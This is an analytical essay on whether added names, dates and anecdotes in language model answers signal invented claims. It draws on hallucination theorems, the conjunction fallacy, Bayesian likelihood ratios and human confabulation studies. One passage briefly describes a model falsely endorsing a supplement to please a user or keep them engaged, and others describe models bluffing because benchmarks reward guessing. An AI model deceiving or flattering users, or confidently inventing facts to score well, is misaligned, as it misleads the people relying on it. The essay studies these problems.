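# Supporting detail as a sign of ungrounded claims in language model outputs

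## What counts as supporting detail, and what it might signal

Language models often add details the user didn't ask for, such as names, dates, figures, quotations, sources and anecdotes. Some of these come from the model's training text, and others are made up. Detail can make an answer look well informed. It could also be a warning sign if models add it mostly when they lack better support for a claim, and software might then use it to flag claims worth checking.

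In an invented example, a user asks a model why a small road bridge in hill country closed. Almost nothing about the bridge is in print. The model replies that floods had undermined the central pier. It adds that the bridge closed in 1931, that the watchman was named Thomas Garrow, and that Garrow stood in the road until dark turning back carts and kept his lantern on the kitchen shelf for the rest of his life.

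A core claim is the statement a reader would act on. Supporting detail is any name, date, number, quotation, source or narrative circumstance that a model adds around it. If the user is an engineer who wants to know whether the riverbed will carry a new bridge, the core claim is the statement about the floods, and the year, the name and the lantern are supporting detail. For a historian compiling a list of closures, the core claim would be the year, 1931. Because the division depends on the reader, a study of supporting detail has to define it before scoring anything.

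A claim is grounded if the model produced it from information in its training, its prompt or a tool result (text that a search engine or other program returns to the model), and ungrounded otherwise. An ungrounded claim can still be true. Floods close many bridges, so a model with no information about a particular bridge could guess correctly that a flood closed it. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for invented content, gives an example of a grounded claim that is false. A model whose training text ends in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 about the most recent Summer Olympics, and it names Tokyo. This agrees with what the model learned, but it is false because Paris had hosted the Games by then. For contrast, the paper describes a model that praises the stock of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist.

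An answer's text doesn't show whether it is grounded, so researchers often use correctness as a proxy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that if the training text contained no errors, a false statement could not be grounded in it. Real training text does contain errors, and a model that repeats one gives an answer that is wrong but grounded.

The remaining distinction is between verifiable and unverifiable detail. A detail is verifiable if a reader could check it against a record independent of the speaker, whether or not anyone has. A reader could check the year 1931 in a local newspaper, and perhaps the name in the wage books, if they survive, but no record would mention the lantern. *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) defines a hallucination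 as an unqualified statement that an expert judges incoherent, factually incorrect or unverified, where "unverified" includes any statement without an adequate source. By that definition, the claim about the lantern is a hallucination even if it is true. The definition may suit a medical reference tool, but it would be a bad one for studying whether unverifiable detail predicts hallucination, because it makes the answer yes by definition.

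### How a model comes to write a name

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text. After "the watchman, a man named", nearly all the probability goes to names, and the program will pick one whether or not the training text ever mentioned a watchman at this bridge. Producing "Thomas" takes the same computation as producing "somebody". Unless the developer has attached a search tool, no separate step looks the man up; as *A practical risk framework for large language model use* explains, the output is a plausible continuation, not a stored fact that was retrieved. The name then becomes part of the text the model continues from, so later sentences tend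 to agree with it and the story is coherent.

The facts that make good supporting detail are also facts a model is unlikely to have learned. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) consider a model that has just finished pretraining, the stage at which it learns to predict text. They prove, for a simplified setting, that its error rate on arbitrary facts should be at least about as high as the share of those facts that occur exactly once in the training text. A watchman's name occurs there once, if at all, while the capitals of countries occur many times.

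Later training could teach the model to leave the name out, but most of the usual tests discourage this. They give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Bluffs on such tests tend to be specific. In the 2025 paper's example, the bluff is "September 30", where an honest answer might be "sometime in autumn". In an example from the 2026 paper, a chatbot was asked what the letters PGGB stand for. It wrongly gave the name of an investment fund and added the supporting detail that it was a closed-end fund trading on the New York Stock Exchange.

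In the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues warn against blaming errors on word-by-word writing itself, since people also speak one word at a time. Known and guessed names may still differ inside the model. When the model has learned a name, it might put most of the probability on that name, and when it has not, it might spread the probability thinly over hundreds. Researchers can look for such differences with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property, such as "this name is invented", from the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to each token). A reader who has only the finished text cannot see these differences, because "Thomas Garrow" looks the same whether the model learned the name or guessed it.

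### Hallucination, confabulation and lying

The usual word for an invented answer is "hallucination". In psychiatry it means perceiving something without a stimulus. In 2000, computer-vision researchers used it approvingly for programs that generated extra pixels to sharpen an image, and it later became a word for errors. *AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024) searched fourteen databases, collected 333 publications that define the term, and found no consistent meaning.

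Some authors prefer the term "confabulation" to "hallucination". Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) argue in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* that a model perceives nothing, so it cannot misperceive. Instead it makes things up, much as patients with certain kinds of brain damage fill a gap in memory with a story and believe it. They define confabulation in terms of incorrect narrative details that the speaker does not recognise as incorrect, which fits Garrow's lantern rather well. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) add in *Confabulation* that the word is more considerate of people with mental illness, and that healthy people confabulate too. The psychiatry researchers de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) also favour the term in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*. They say that a model that repeats an error from its training text is misinformed and has not confabulated, a distinction close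 to the one between grounded and ungrounded claims.

Others like neither word. Maleki and colleagues note that "confabulation" has its own ties to mental illness. An essay in Undark (2023) objected that both terms suggest a malfunction, when the inventions follow directly from how developers designed the system. *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, in Scientific American, prefers "bullshit", in the technical sense of speech that is indifferent to truth. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, reject all three metaphors. They argue that the meaning of "confabulation" varies too much between disciplines, and that its memory sense requires someone who seems to remember an event from their own past, which a chatbot does not have. That is a fair objection to the metaphor, but the question about supporting detail depends only on the observation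 that models fill gaps, which the objection does not affect.

A more practical problem is that researchers who use the word "confabulation" disagree about which errors it covers. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* defines a confabulation as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant things such as the random seed. Its example is a model that sometimes gives the right target for the drug sotorasib and sometimes a wrong one, under identical instructions. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reserve the word for confident errors that survive every rephrasing and sampling setting they try; if any variant produces the correct answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". The sotorasib error is therefore a confabulation only under the first definition. If a model confidently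 gave a watchman a different wrong name on every attempt, the error would meet both definitions. Kim and colleagues also cite a study of researchers' preferences in which 40.46% chose another word, "fabrication".

In its older, broader sense, confabulation means filling a gap in knowledge with invented content, without intent to deceive. This definition avoids this dispute because it does not depend on whether an error recurs when the question is asked again.

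Hallucination and confabulation differ from lying because they involve no intent to deceive. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that falsely tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may lack the facts and continue the text in a plausible way. It may have evidence to the contrary but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective that the false belief serves, such as keeping the user engaged. Only the last case resembles a lie, and to establish it they would want evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents the deception as advancing it, and selects the output for that reason. The output is identical in all three cases. Findings about human liars, who know the truth and hide it, may therefore not apply to a model that lacks the facts. Such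 a model has no truth to hide, so its output may not show the signs that come from the effort of hiding.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

If detailed answers contained more mistakes in a study, that could mean several things, and only one of them would help the engineer with the bridge.

The length question is whether longer answers contain more errors. To study it, researchers can split an answer into separate facts and compute its factual precision, the share of those facts that evidence supports. The number of errors can increase with length while precision stays the same. If nine facts in ten are right at any length, an answer with ten facts has one error on average and an answer with a hundred has ten, but the opening statement is equally reliable in both.

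The added-detail question is whether the details are less reliable than the claim they surround. Floods may really have closed the bridge, and the training text may include a good source for this, even though the model invented Garrow, the watchman. An editor would want to know this so she could cut the watchman and keep the reason, but she would learn nothing about the reason from finding that he was invented.

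The core-claim question is whether the presence of detail makes the core claim less likely to be true. Only this question directly tests detail as a detector. Ideally it would ask whether the claim is grounded, but truth is usually what researchers can check. To answer it, they have to score the core claim separately from the detail and compare answers that have detail with answers that lack it. The answers also have to be about the same subject, or at least about equally obscure ones. Asked about a famous bridge, a model can give a year, an engineer and an anecdote because its training text is full of them, and detail would then go together with truth. Asked about an obscure bridge, it might both give a wrong reason and invent a watchman. Detail and error would then rise together, but the detail would add nothing for a reader who already knows that the bridge is obscure. It is not clear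 in advance which of these effects is larger.

Unverifiable detail makes the added-detail question very hard to study, since nobody can mark the lantern right or wrong. The core-claim question can still be studied if a record exists of why the bridge closed. A detector would also be most useful when details are unverifiable, because a reader who can check the year 1931 in an old newspaper has little need of a statistical hint.

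### Cues, and how to read an AUC

A cue is any feature that an observer can record without knowing whether the claim is grounded, and that may appear more often in grounded claims than in ungrounded ones, or the reverse. Examples are the presence of a personal name, the number of dates, and a hedge such as "I think". Some cues, such as narrativity (how much a text reads like a story), are scored by a trained classifier. Sui and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on Reddit posts labelled by experts and used its score, a number between 0 and 1. Psychologists have worked with such cues for much longer. Reality monitoring is their term for telling whether a memory came from perception or imagination, and also for a lie-detection method based on the idea that perceived and imagined events leave different kinds of detail in a person's account.

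A detector turns one or more cues into a score. The standard measure of its performance is the AUC, also written AUROC. This is the chance that the detector scores a random ungrounded item above a random grounded one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. A value below 0.5 means that ungrounded items tend to score lower than grounded ones. For example, an AUC of 0.35 for "amount of detail" would mean that more detailed answers tend to be the grounded ones.

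A cue's likelihood ratio is how often it appears with ungrounded claims divided by how often it appears with grounded ones. Hedging is a convenient example because it is unrelated to supporting detail. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) recorded which of the models' answers contained a hedge, and found one in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right answers. If wrong answers stand in for ungrounded claims and right answers for grounded ones, the likelihood ratio for hedging is about 2.2.

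Suppose we draw one wrong answer and one right answer at random and guess that the hedged one is wrong. In about 22% of such pairs, only the wrong answer has a hedge, so the guess is correct. In about 8%, only the right answer has one, so the guess is incorrect. In the other 70%, either both answers have a hedge or neither does, so we have to pick at random and are correct half the time. Overall, we are correct in about 57% of pairs (22% plus half of 70%), which is an AUC of 0.57. *Wrong with Confidence* reports 0.56 using a slightly finer three-level code.

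The same data look much more impressive as error rates. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%, a gap of almost 24 points. The AUC stays low because three in four wrong answers had no hedge. Unlike the AUC, the 64% figure also depends on the base rate, which is the share of claims that are ungrounded before anyone considers a cue. The figures imply that roughly 44% of the answers in that study were wrong. If a model erred one time in twenty but hedged at the same rates among wrong and correct answers, the AUC would not change, but about nine in ten of its hedged answers would be correct.

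## What probability theory predicts about detail and truth

Suppose a model claims that floods closed the hill-country bridge, then adds five details about the year, the watchman and his lantern. If the claim has a 90% chance of being true, and each detail has a 90% chance of being true given that everything before it is true, then the chance that the whole answer is true is 0.9^6, or about 53%. Under the conjunction rule, the probability that two statements are both true cannot exceed the probability of either one alone. Each added detail lowers the probability that the whole answer is true, unless that detail is certain given the rest.

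The chance that floods closed the bridge is still 90%. About 47% of such answers would contain a false statement, but in almost four-fifths of those the core claim would be true and only the details wrong. The rule therefore helps answer the length question, whether longer answers contain more errors. (Real answers may contain more errors than the rule implies, since some experiments have found that factual precision also falls with length.) The rule doesn't settle the core-claim question, because it compares a claim with the same claim plus a detail, not detailed answers with plain ones.

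### Why detail persuades

People often judge a detailed account to be more probable than a bare one. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) gave 142 undergraduates a sketch of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option cannot be more probable, but 85% chose it. Tversky and Kahneman call this error the conjunction fallacy. They argue that people judge probability by resemblance, and that adding feminism makes the description more like Linda.

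Tversky and Kahneman tested whether students had taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist". They had another 119 students rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, which gave them no reason to read it that way, and 82% still rated the conjunction higher. The wording of a question can greatly affect how many people make the error. In a problem about heart attacks, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack at any age. When the question asked for numbers out of 100 men, only 25% made the error.

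Some of the problems involved a cause and its effect, like the story of the bridge. One group of students estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America in 1983 that would drown more than 1,000 people. Another group estimated the chance of a Californian earthquake causing such a flood. The average estimates were 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood. Professional forecasters also gave the more detailed event a higher probability. They put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations at 0.14%, and the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by a suspension at 0.47%. The online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody could have taken the shorter one to mean "suspension but no invasion".

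Tversky and Kahneman apply this to an attorney whose guesses about a motive can strengthen a case by making it more coherent, although they can only lower its probability. They quote Pooh-Bah in *The Mikado* on "corroborative details intended to give artistic verisimilitude", which also describes Garrow's lantern. They designed their problems to produce errors, so the percentages don't show how often readers make this mistake in ordinary life. The experiments also tested only readers' judgments, and provide no evidence about whether detailed accounts are less reliable.

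Readers may still be right to treat detail as evidence for the core claim if informed speakers give more of it than uninformed ones. For example, a witness who can describe the watchman may well have been at the bridge. Even then, the full account is less probable than the core claim alone.

### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule gives the strength of such evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, here the chance that a claim is ungrounded divided by the chance that it is grounded:

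odds after seeing detail = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose 20% of claims are ungrounded, which gives odds of 0.25, and that 60% of ungrounded claims and 40% of grounded ones include detail. The likelihood ratio for detail is then 60/40, or 1.5, which raises the odds to 0.375, or a probability of 27%. The ratio for a claim without detail is 40/60, which lowers the probability to 14%. These changes are modest. Detail would need a ratio of 4 to make a claim as likely to be ungrounded as grounded. At a ratio of 1, detail doesn't change the probability, and below 1 it makes a claim less likely to be ungrounded.

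The ratios for separate details can be multiplied only if, among both grounded and ungrounded claims, the presence of one detail doesn't make the others more likely. That seems unrealistic, because a model that has named a watchman will tend to go on writing about him. Multiplying the ratios for five details at 1.5 each would give 7.6 and bring the probability to about 65%, but the combined ratio for the whole story might be little more than 1.5.

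Bayes' rule doesn't determine the ratio. One argument for a ratio above 1 is that a model with no information about the core claim probably has none about the details either, and may make up both. Another is that training rewards guesses. Both arguments have some theoretical support.

### Why a calibrated model must invent some facts

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, study arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. Their example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday because the reviews were good. If 20% of such facts in the training text appear exactly once, then by a classical result, the Good-Turing estimate, about 20% of such facts in fresh text from the same source will be absent from the training text. Roughly, the facts that appear once were nearly left out, so their number indicates how many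 were left out entirely.

A model is calibrated, in their sense, if the facts it generates with a given probability turn up in real text at that rate on average. Since 20% of facts in fresh text are new, a calibrated model has to put about 20% of its probability on statements it has never seen. It cannot tell which of them are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods. In the simplest version of the theorem, the following holds with at least 99% probability:

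hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are very small when the training set is large and the type of fact has many false alternatives.

Under the theorem, a model can still get facts it has seen only once right. Kalai and Vempala construct a model that memorises and correctly repeats every fact in its training text, and spreads the remaining probability over statements it has never seen. This model is almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is no higher than the share of facts seen once. A model could therefore have learned Garrow's name even if only one newspaper printed it.

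The theorem assumes that the training text has no errors, that the documents are independent samples from an unchanging world, that false statements far outnumber facts, and that no unseen statement is much more likely than the others. It also assumes that there is no prompt and that each document contains at most one arbitrary fact. The last assumption matters most here, because a document with one fact can't have a core claim with details around it. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that several facts in a document might make models less likely to hallucinate, in which case their bound would not apply.

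The theorem suggests that the risk depends on the type of detail. Many facts in local anecdotes may appear only once in the training data, but references to books and articles usually appear several times, in catalogues and on their authors' web pages. The theorem therefore gives no statistical reason for models to invent references. Models still invent them, and Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be the reason.

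Kalai and colleagues (2025) extend the result to models that receive a prompt and can answer "I don't know". They consider using the model to sort statements, half valid and half random errors, by whether it gives each one a probability above a cutoff. They prove that the model's error rate in generating text is at least about twice its error rate in sorting, minus small corrections. A model that has never seen a person's birthday cannot sort the correct date from the 364 wrong ones, so it will generate wrong dates. If 20% of a billion training examples about birthdays were one-offs, their bound for arbitrary facts would put the minimum error rate at about 19%, less any miscalibration. This bound assumes error-free training text, one way of writing each fact, and correct answers that are random and unrelated across questions.

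Both theorems apply to calibrated models, which pretraining tends to produce. Later training can make a model less calibrated and more truthful. In a summary of the work for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain.

### Rewards for guessing and rewards for detail

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after later training because tests give no credit for "I don't know". They prove that abstaining is never the best choice on such a test, because at least one possible answer has some chance of being right. The proof assumes only that every answer scores one point or nothing and that the list of possible answers is finite. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined in 2025, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Penalties for wrong answers would change the incentive.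 If a wrong answer loses three points, guessing scores better on average than abstaining only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. At 60%, the expected score for guessing is 0.6 − 3 × 0.4, or −0.6.

In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues had each of four models answer 4,326 short factual questions twice and abstain when it judged its two answers inconsistent. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the scores imply that this cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9%. It also cut right answers from 71% to 61%, so a leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank the more careful version lower. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) changed the training reward to give models some credit for saying "I don't know". Moderate credit significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.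 These experiments included mathematics problems, so the findings support the idea that rewards affect guessing but are not evidence about names and anecdotes.

These results explain why a model would guess at the reason the bridge closed, but not why it would add a watchman. For open-ended questions, Kalai and colleagues suggest counting a response as an error if it contains any falsehood. Under that rule, the bare claim about the floods would score an expected 0.9 points and the version with five details only 0.53, so training with such a grader should teach a model to leave Garrow out.

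A human rater who cannot check the details might prefer the more detailed answer, much as Tversky and Kahneman's students did. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that if the reward favours verbosity and confidence over accuracy, training will push a model towards "detailed fabrications", but it does not measure this effect. Even if the argument is right, the likelihood ratio could stay near 1, because a rater who likes detail will reward it in grounded answers too.

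In the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. All three gave a wrong title and a wrong year, along with the name of a university. ChatGPT named the right university, Carnegie Mellon, so one of its details was true although the core claim was false. A correct answer could easily have included a year and a university too. We can learn from fabrications like these how often ungrounded answers have detail, but that is only the numerator of the ratio. The theorems don't supply the denominator, which is how often grounded answers have detail. The calibration results and the grading result have no term for detail, so they don't imply that a guess will have more of it than a grounded answer.

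### Why detail could be a good sign

The main argument for a ratio below 1 is that models can give more grounded detail on familiar topics, such as a famous bridge. Kalai and colleagues note that models seldom err on frequently repeated facts such as Einstein's birthday. They don't address whether answers on such topics are also more detailed, though this seems plausible.

Detail could also be reassuring if models adjusted it to their confidence. Tversky and Kahneman discuss how a cooperative but uncertain speaker has to balance being useful against being right. A forecast of 6% to 9% inflation, for example, is more useful than one of 3% to 12% but less likely to be right. Such a speaker would say "1931" when fairly sure and "around 1930" otherwise, so a precise date would be a sign of knowledge. If developers rewarded models for leaving out doubtful details, the remaining details would be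 grounded more often. The ratio might therefore differ between models, and a detector that worked on one model might fail on its successor.

### When familiar and obscure topics are mixed

Gap-filling and familiarity can both affect the same set of answers. The following invented figures are for 1,000 answers, 600 on familiar topics and 400 on obscure ones.

| Topic | Grounded answers | Detailed, among grounded | Ungrounded answers | Detailed, among ungrounded | Likelihood ratio |
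|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 570 | 456 (80%) | 30 | 27 (90%) | 1.13 |
| Obscure | 200 | 40 (20%) | 200 | 60 (30%) | 1.5 |
| All | 770 | 496 (64%) | 230 | 87 (38%) | 0.59 |

Ungrounded answers are more likely to be detailed than grounded ones on both familiar topics (90% against 80%) and obscure topics (30% against 20%). When we pool the answers, however, ungrounded answers are much less likely to be detailed, an example of Simpson's paradox. This happens because 83% of the detailed answers are about familiar topics, where only one answer in twenty is ungrounded, while most of the plain answers are about obscure topics, where half are ungrounded. In the pooled figures, detail therefore mostly indicates that a topic is familiar. As a detector of ungrounded answers, detail has an AUC of 0.55 within each kind of topic and 0.37 overall.

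The right ratio depends on what the reader knows. The pooled ratio is correct for someone who cannot tell whether a topic is familiar. Across all topics, 15% of detailed answers are ungrounded, compared with 34% of plain ones. But the engineer knows that the bridge is obscure. Among obscure topics, 60% of detailed answers are ungrounded, compared with 47% of plain ones, so Garrow's story should make the engineer somewhat more doubtful. Applying the pooled ratio to the 50% base rate for obscure topics would give 37%, and the engineer would wrongly find the story reassuring. Obscurity is also a much stronger cue than detail in this example, since 87% of ungrounded answers and 26% of grounded ones are about obscure topics, a ratio of about 3.3.

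Mixing types of request can also make detail look like a warning sign when it isn't one. Suppose a model receives 400 quick factual questions and 400 requests for local history. Of the quick answers, 5% are ungrounded and 10% are detailed. Of the histories, 40% are ungrounded and 90% are detailed. Suppose also that within each type, grounded and ungrounded answers are equally likely to be detailed, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 for each type. In the pooled data, 146 of the 180 ungrounded answers and 254 of the 620 grounded answers are detailed, for a ratio of about 2. A study of the pooled answers would find that detail roughly doubles the odds that an answer is ungrounded, although detail provides no further evidence once the reader knows the type of request.

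## Clinical and experimental studies of human confabulation

Studies of confabulation offer evidence on whether speakers give more detail when they lack information, a question probability theory doesn't settle. Some evidence comes from patients who confabulate after brain damage, because doctors and relatives often know the truth and can compare it with what the patient says. Experiments on healthy people provide more evidence, because an experimenter can trick participants into making an ungrounded claim and then count the details they give with it.

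### Patients and types of confabulation

The classic descriptions of confabulation concern Korsakoff syndrome, a severe memory disorder that follows a lack of vitamin B1, often after years of heavy drinking. Confabulation also occurs after an aneurysm (a bulge in a weak artery wall) bursts in the anterior communicating artery, which supplies part of the frontal lobes. Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015), in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, report more than 20 brain areas where damage can lead to confabulation.

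*Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (Kopelman, 2023) describes a patient called C, a 61-year-old man who drank a bottle of whisky a day. It was the early 2000s, but C gave the year as 1976 and his age as 42. He said he had not seen his brother for a long time because the brother had moved abroad, but the brother visited him every week. After about ten weeks in hospital, he said he had been there for two days, then described working with chickens, "sorting them out, weighing them".

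*A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* (Bernecker, 2017) summarises four types of confabulation distinguished by the neurologist Armin Schnider. Intrusions are occasional errors in memory tests, such as changing a detail when retelling a story. Momentary confabulations are false but plausible remarks in conversation; many authors call them "provoked" if a question prompted them. Fantastic confabulations have no basis in reality and make no sense. In behaviourally spontaneous confabulation, an amnesic, disoriented patient acts on the false beliefs. Dalla Barba and La Corte mention a man who said he had to buy clothes at the general store, and who tried to leave the hospital because a taxi was waiting downstairs.

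Authors don't use these terms consistently. Schnider (2003) notes that some use "spontaneous", which originally meant unprompted, to mean grandiose and wide-ranging as well. This makes it hard to compare how often each type occurs across studies.

### Most confabulations are ordinary

Dalla Barba and La Corte hold that most confabulations are plausible, and that an observer who doesn't know the patient's life cannot tell them from true memories. Typically, the patient reports a habit or a repeated event as something that happened on one occasion. In studies by Dalla Barba's group, bizarre or fantastic stories accounted for less than 5% of all confabulations.

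Moscovitch (1995), in a chapter titled *Confabulation*, writes instead that commonplace confabulations occur "just as often" as fantastic ones, which would make roughly half of them fantastic. The count from Dalla Barba's group is probably the better guide, because a commonplace confabulation, unlike a fantastic one, is noticed only if somebody checks it. However, structured questions about a patient's life may draw more ordinary answers than free conversation does.

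The case of patient MG shows how easily a confabulation can be mistaken for the truth. While waiting for a brain scan, MG told the radiologist that he had come to the hospital that day with a friend who was being admitted to the neurology department. He said the friend's neurologist had noticed that MG had neurological problems too and had sent him for a scan. There was no friend, but the story explained why MG was there, and the radiologist suspected nothing.

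Dalla Barba and La Corte also give two patients' accounts of how their illness began. The accounts contain about the same amount of detail, but only CA's is a confabulation. CA, a 67-year-old with Korsakoff syndrome, said that her illness started with a bad sore throat, that she couldn't swallow or go to school, and that her mother called the doctor. CD, a 33-year-old describing the onset of meningitis, said that she woke up with a strong headache, started throwing up and couldn't keep her eyes open.

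Once we know CA's age, the school and the mother show that her story is false. If she had mentioned only the sore throat, this would have been harder to catch. The details are useful here because a listener can check them against other facts, not because there are many of them. However, Dalla Barba and La Corte chose this pair as an illustration, so we can't use it to estimate how often uninformed listeners would be fooled. To measure that, researchers would have to ask such listeners to sort many true and false accounts.

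Some clinical observations suggest that patients give less detail when their memory fails. According to Moscovitch, the most common error of confabulating patients is to give no answer, or one with little detail. Kopelman reports that the patient C became much more fluent when asked about his time in the Air Force 35 years earlier, describing the badge on the chief technician's arm and the electrical equipment that his own section provided. In a standard interview, C had scored full marks for facts about his childhood and zero for recent facts, so he seems to have given more detail about a period he remembered better. This is the same familiarity effect seen when a language model can say a lot about a famous bridge.

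### Fantastic stories and defended errors

Other confabulations are full of detail. Moscovitch retells a case in which a seascape painting in the examiner's office prompted a patient to give a fantastic account of his life as a sailor. Patients blinded by damage to the visual cortex may insist that they see well and describe in detail a person who isn't there.

Stories like the sailor's are strong evidence of confabulation, but they would make a poor detector. If 5% of confabulations were fantastic and true memories never were, a detector that flagged every fantastic story would have no false positives but would miss 95% of confabulations, giving an AUC of about 0.53. It would also measure a story's absurdity rather than its level of detail.

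Detail can also build up when someone challenges a false claim. Moscovitch interviewed a 61-year-old man with widespread frontal damage after surgery for a bleed near the anterior communicating artery. The man, whom Bortolotti (2017) calls Henry in *Stranger than Fiction*, had been married for over 30 years but said it was about four months. He also said he had four children, the eldest aged 32, and laughed, saying "Not bad for 4 months!"

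When the interviewer asked how this was possible, Henry said that the children were adopted. When pressed, he said that he and his wife had adopted Brenda and Bob before the wedding, and Joe and Dina since. He then said that he had been married before and divorced. The interviewer pointed out that this would be difficult for a Catholic, and Henry replied that the first marriage was invalid.

Henry's claim that he had been married for four months is what Moscovitch calls a primary confabulation, meaning a patient's first, honest answer to a question. His claim that the children were adopted is a secondary confabulation, which patients produce to explain away an inconsistency. Moscovitch thinks Henry probably invented all the later details because a four-month marriage conflicted with having four grown children.

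Of the clinical cases here, Henry's best supports the idea that detail is a warning sign, since he invented a series of details to support one false claim. But the interviewer asked for most of them. A man who really had married late and adopted grown children would also have given names and explanations under the same questioning. To estimate a likelihood ratio, we would need interviews with truthful people whose lives sound equally odd. Henry's case suggests that detail added after a challenge should be studied separately from detail in a first answer.

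Henry gave ages for his sons that were close to the truth, but he was badly wrong about the length of his marriage. Some of his details were more reliable than the core claim, so checking them would have given false reassurance about the marriage.

### Reasons for choices people did not make

Experiments on "choice blindness" measure detail directly. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. On three trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

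Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26% when swaps they identified afterwards were included. In most trials, people explained a choice they had not made. *Choice Blindness* (2006), a doctoral thesis, reports the same effect with the taste and smell of consumer goods instead of faces, with participants detecting no more than a third of the swaps.

The core claim in a swapped trial is "I chose her because of this", and the features the participant mentions are the supporting detail. Some of these features belonged only to the rejected face, as when someone who had picked the dark-haired woman said "because I love blondes".

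Three raters, who did not know which trials were swapped, scored each explanation for detail on a scale from 1 to 5. They found no difference between real and swapped choices. The average score was 3.1, so the explanations overall had enough detail for a difference to show. Explanations averaged 33 characters for real choices and 38 for swapped ones, which was not a significant difference.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, repeated the experiment with 80 people. They analysed the wording of 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of swapped ones. Some participants simply gave their reasons, in 20 words on average. For others, the experimenter nodded and asked follow-up questions for up to a minute, which raised the average to 97 words. The researchers expected this prompting to make any invention easier to see.

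The researchers found no significant difference between explanations of real and swapped choices in the number of words, rare words, hedges or pauses, or in the share of each explanation that was about the choice. The exception was nouns, which made up 8.9% of the words in the long explanations of real choices and 7.8% in those of swapped ones. When the researchers counted only specific nouns, such as "eyebrows" or "earrings", the difference was no longer significant.

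Dividing the researchers' statistic for nouns by the number of possible pairs of real and swapped explanations gives an AUC of 0.40 for a detector that treats more nouns as a sign of confabulation. Treating fewer nouns as the sign gives 0.60. Even this weak effect may be due to chance, because it didn't appear in the short explanations or in those from 2005, and the researchers had tested more than 30 measures. They acknowledge that none of their differences would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for so many tests.

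The experiment behind these null results could have missed a weak cue, but it would very probably have detected a strong one. With samples of this size, a measure needs an AUC of roughly 0.58 or more, or 0.42 or less, to reach significance. The word counts were also sensitive enough to detect more than twenty differences between men's and women's explanations.

This is the closest the human studies come to testing the core-claim question. The same people did the same task in both conditions, so a mixture of familiar and obscure topics cannot explain the result. But participants could see the photograph as they spoke, so they could describe the hair and eyes without inventing anything. A model with no information about a bridge has nothing similar to describe.

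The explanations of real choices may not have been grounded either. Bortolotti discusses an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson (1977) in which people chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to take the pair on the far right, but gave reasons such as softness or colour and never mentioned position. In a commentary on the face experiments, Moore and Haggard (2006) suggest that the same processes may produce our reasons for real choices and for swapped ones. Vogel (2024), in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, similarly concludes that people explain their own behaviour with the mechanisms they use to interpret other people's.

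If they are right, the experiments partly compared one set of ungrounded explanations with another, so we should expect similar amounts of detail in both, whether or not detail is a useful cue. I think this is the more serious of the two problems because no analysis of the wording could fix it.

### False memories that feel vivid

Confabulating patients may have a vivid sense of remembering things that never happened. Moulin (2013), in *Disordered recognition memory*, describes two patients with dementia who seemed to have constant déjà vu and made a very high number of false recognitions.

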